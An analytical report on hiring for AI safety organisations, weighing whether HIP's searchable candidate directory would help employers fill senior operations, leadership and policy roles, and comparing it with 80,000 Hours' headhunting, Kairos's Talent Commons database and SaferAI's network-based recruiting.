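### Would a searchable list solve these employers' problems?

AI safety employers often have hundreds of applicants for a job and still can't fill it. One organisation told interviewers in 2026 that 670 people had applied for a special projects role. That July, someone who works on growing the AI safety field checked 27 searches for senior operations staff and found that only seven had ended in a hire in the previous six months. Some of these searches, at organisations with fewer than ten staff, had taken up the equivalent of one full-time employee for several months.

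An employer can avoid receiving 670 applications by inviting people from the directory instead of advertising, but if it does both, it has to read directory profiles as well as the applications.

The directory may help employers a little with the problem of AI-written applications. Recruiters in the 2026 interviews described CVs that matched the job advert suspiciously well, from applicants who could not discuss the listed experience on a call. Members usually fill in their directory profiles before a vacancy appears, so they can't have tailored them to the advert, though they can still exaggerate.

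Whether more names would help fill the empty posts depends on why they are empty. The field-builder first suspected that very few senior operations people understood AI safety and cared about it. After talking to about 100 people, not all of them senior, the field-builder concluded that many did. Employers were rejecting some at the first stage, and others in the final round because they did not seem to fit the organisation's culture. In the separate interviews, one hiring manager reported finding at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance, and so does not need a database to find more.

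This calls for caution, because the field-builder mostly met people who were keen to be placed, and the employers who turned them down may have seen weak work tests. One organisation in the interviews found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. If that is common, employers are right to test people hard but may be choosing the wrong people to test. The directory could help them find some of the less obvious candidates, provided they don't filter those people out before testing them.

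The directory could be more useful for jobs that employers do not advertise. Of roughly 200 open AI safety roles that the field-builder was tracking, only about 110 were fully public. Around half of the successful senior operations searches were closed rounds, in which the employer chooses whom to invite. The directory lets employers find good candidates who have no contacts in the field and would not otherwise hear about the job. But employers probably use closed rounds partly because they want candidates recommended by someone they trust.

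### Finding people who can lead

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, asked more than ten hiring managers what they needed. The managers had the most trouble finding people who could own and lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. Since few people have years of AI safety experience, they would accept a record of excellent work on similar projects elsewhere instead.

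That should suit a directory built around experienced professionals. An employer can filter for people who have managed staff or a large budget, then read their CVs for projects they have led. But staff and budget size are only a rough guide to how independently someone can work. Someone who managed forty people at a large company may have had a finance team, a legal department and a boss who set the priorities, and might have none of these at an AI safety nonprofit with twelve staff. A filter for management experience would also exclude an engineer who built an important system alone but never managed anyone.

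Concern about AI risk is even harder to search for. BlueDot's hiring managers wanted people who could explain in their own terms why the work matters, and who ideally had made career choices that reflected this. The directory's fields for cause interests and familiarity with EA reveal very little about either. BlueDot has some interest in stressing motivation, since it recommends its own course as a way to show it. But small nonprofits that cannot match technology companies' salaries have good reason to care about motivation.

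HIP built the directory partly because employers struggle to judge experience from outside the movement. In the 2026 interviews, three AI safety organisations also said they had difficulty assessing credentials from other fields. Someone with more than 20 years in applied public health, much of it in government, said that several people had called former government employees too "rigid and rule-bound" for AI work. This person replied that public health staff constantly have to make decisions with very little information.

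The directory helps employers find someone with a career like this but does little to help them judge it. An employer who thinks government managers are too rigid would still think so after seeing figures for the person's experience, staff and budget.

Many policy jobs are also tied to Washington or Brussels, and some government posts require a particular citizenship or a security clearance. HIP offers a location filter but has not mentioned filters for citizenship or clearance, so an employer would have to check the CV or ask. A think tank hiring a policy lead also wants someone whose calls officials will return, and it would normally find that out from the officials or from former colleagues.

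### Where else do they look?

80,000 Hours is probably the directory's closest competitor for AI safety hiring. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it reported that it had restarted its headhunting programme and narrowed its main focus to making the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. De Santis reported that by August 2026 the headhunters had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the previous quarter and had helped to place more than 40 people since 2025.

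AI employers have plenty of demand for candidates from a database, at least when a headhunter picks them. The 79 organisations all work on AI and all asked for help within three months, whereas HIP's larger total of 290 covers every cause and may include inactive organisations.

The placement figure also shows that searches rarely end in a hire. 80,000 Hours ran more than four times as many searches in that quarter as it had made known placements since the start of 2025. Some of those searches may still lead to hires, and it was running fewer searches earlier. Even so, an AI safety employer who searches HIP's directory once, without a headhunter, could easily hire no one.

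About half of the people hired through 80,000 Hours' headhunting searches were not in its database, and some of them may be in HIP's. An employer that already uses 80,000 Hours' headhunters gains only from the people in HIP's directory whom the headhunters don't already have, and neither organisation has published how much the two databases overlap. 80,000 Hours may also close part of the gap itself, as it was hiring someone to find more candidates through partnerships with fellowships and other organisations.

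Kairos, a nonprofit that builds up the AI safety field, is trying to connect several organisations' candidates through a shared database called Talent Commons. In the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Contract Software Engineer* listing, Kairos sought someone to build a database that would, with candidates' consent, link organisations such as MATS, 80,000 Hours and Horizon, which places technology experts in US policy jobs. It expected the work to take three to five months. The board's *Head of Talent Operations* listing was for someone to lead Talent Commons and match early-career people from well-known programmes with jobs.

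Talent Commons would start with people whom an AI safety programme has already selected, and often trained, whereas HIP mainly seeks people with long careers in other fields. An employer would probably do better with Talent Commons when hiring a junior researcher, but might do better with HIP when hiring a finance director.

In 2026, commenters pointed the director of Frame to both databases as ways around the slow sharing of candidates between organisations. With HIP's directory, Frame could have asked for access once instead of negotiating with each organisation, but it would have found only people who had signed up with HIP. The directory also would not have fixed the director's other complaint, that candidates must answer much the same questions for every application. The director had been frustrated enough to build a rough tool for the job over a weekend.

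SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks, relies much more on personal contact. Its guide to finding candidates recommends searching employees' own networks and asking MATS, Successif, 80,000 Hours "and others" for shortlists. It also recommends asking well-connected people for names on a call, since they rarely stop to think when answering an email, and asking them who has a particular skill instead of who is the best person they know. The guide's author had doubted that asking each promising person for more names would work, but found that many people who did not want a new job were happy to spend time suggesting others.

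SaferAI does not mention HIP, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't use the directory, because "and others" could include almost anyone. The bigger problem for HIP is that SaferAI thinks the best people for a role probably won't apply, so it wants to approach them, stay in touch if they say no, and try again later. People join HIP's directory because they are open to moving. If SaferAI is right, many of the people it most wants to hire will never create a profile.
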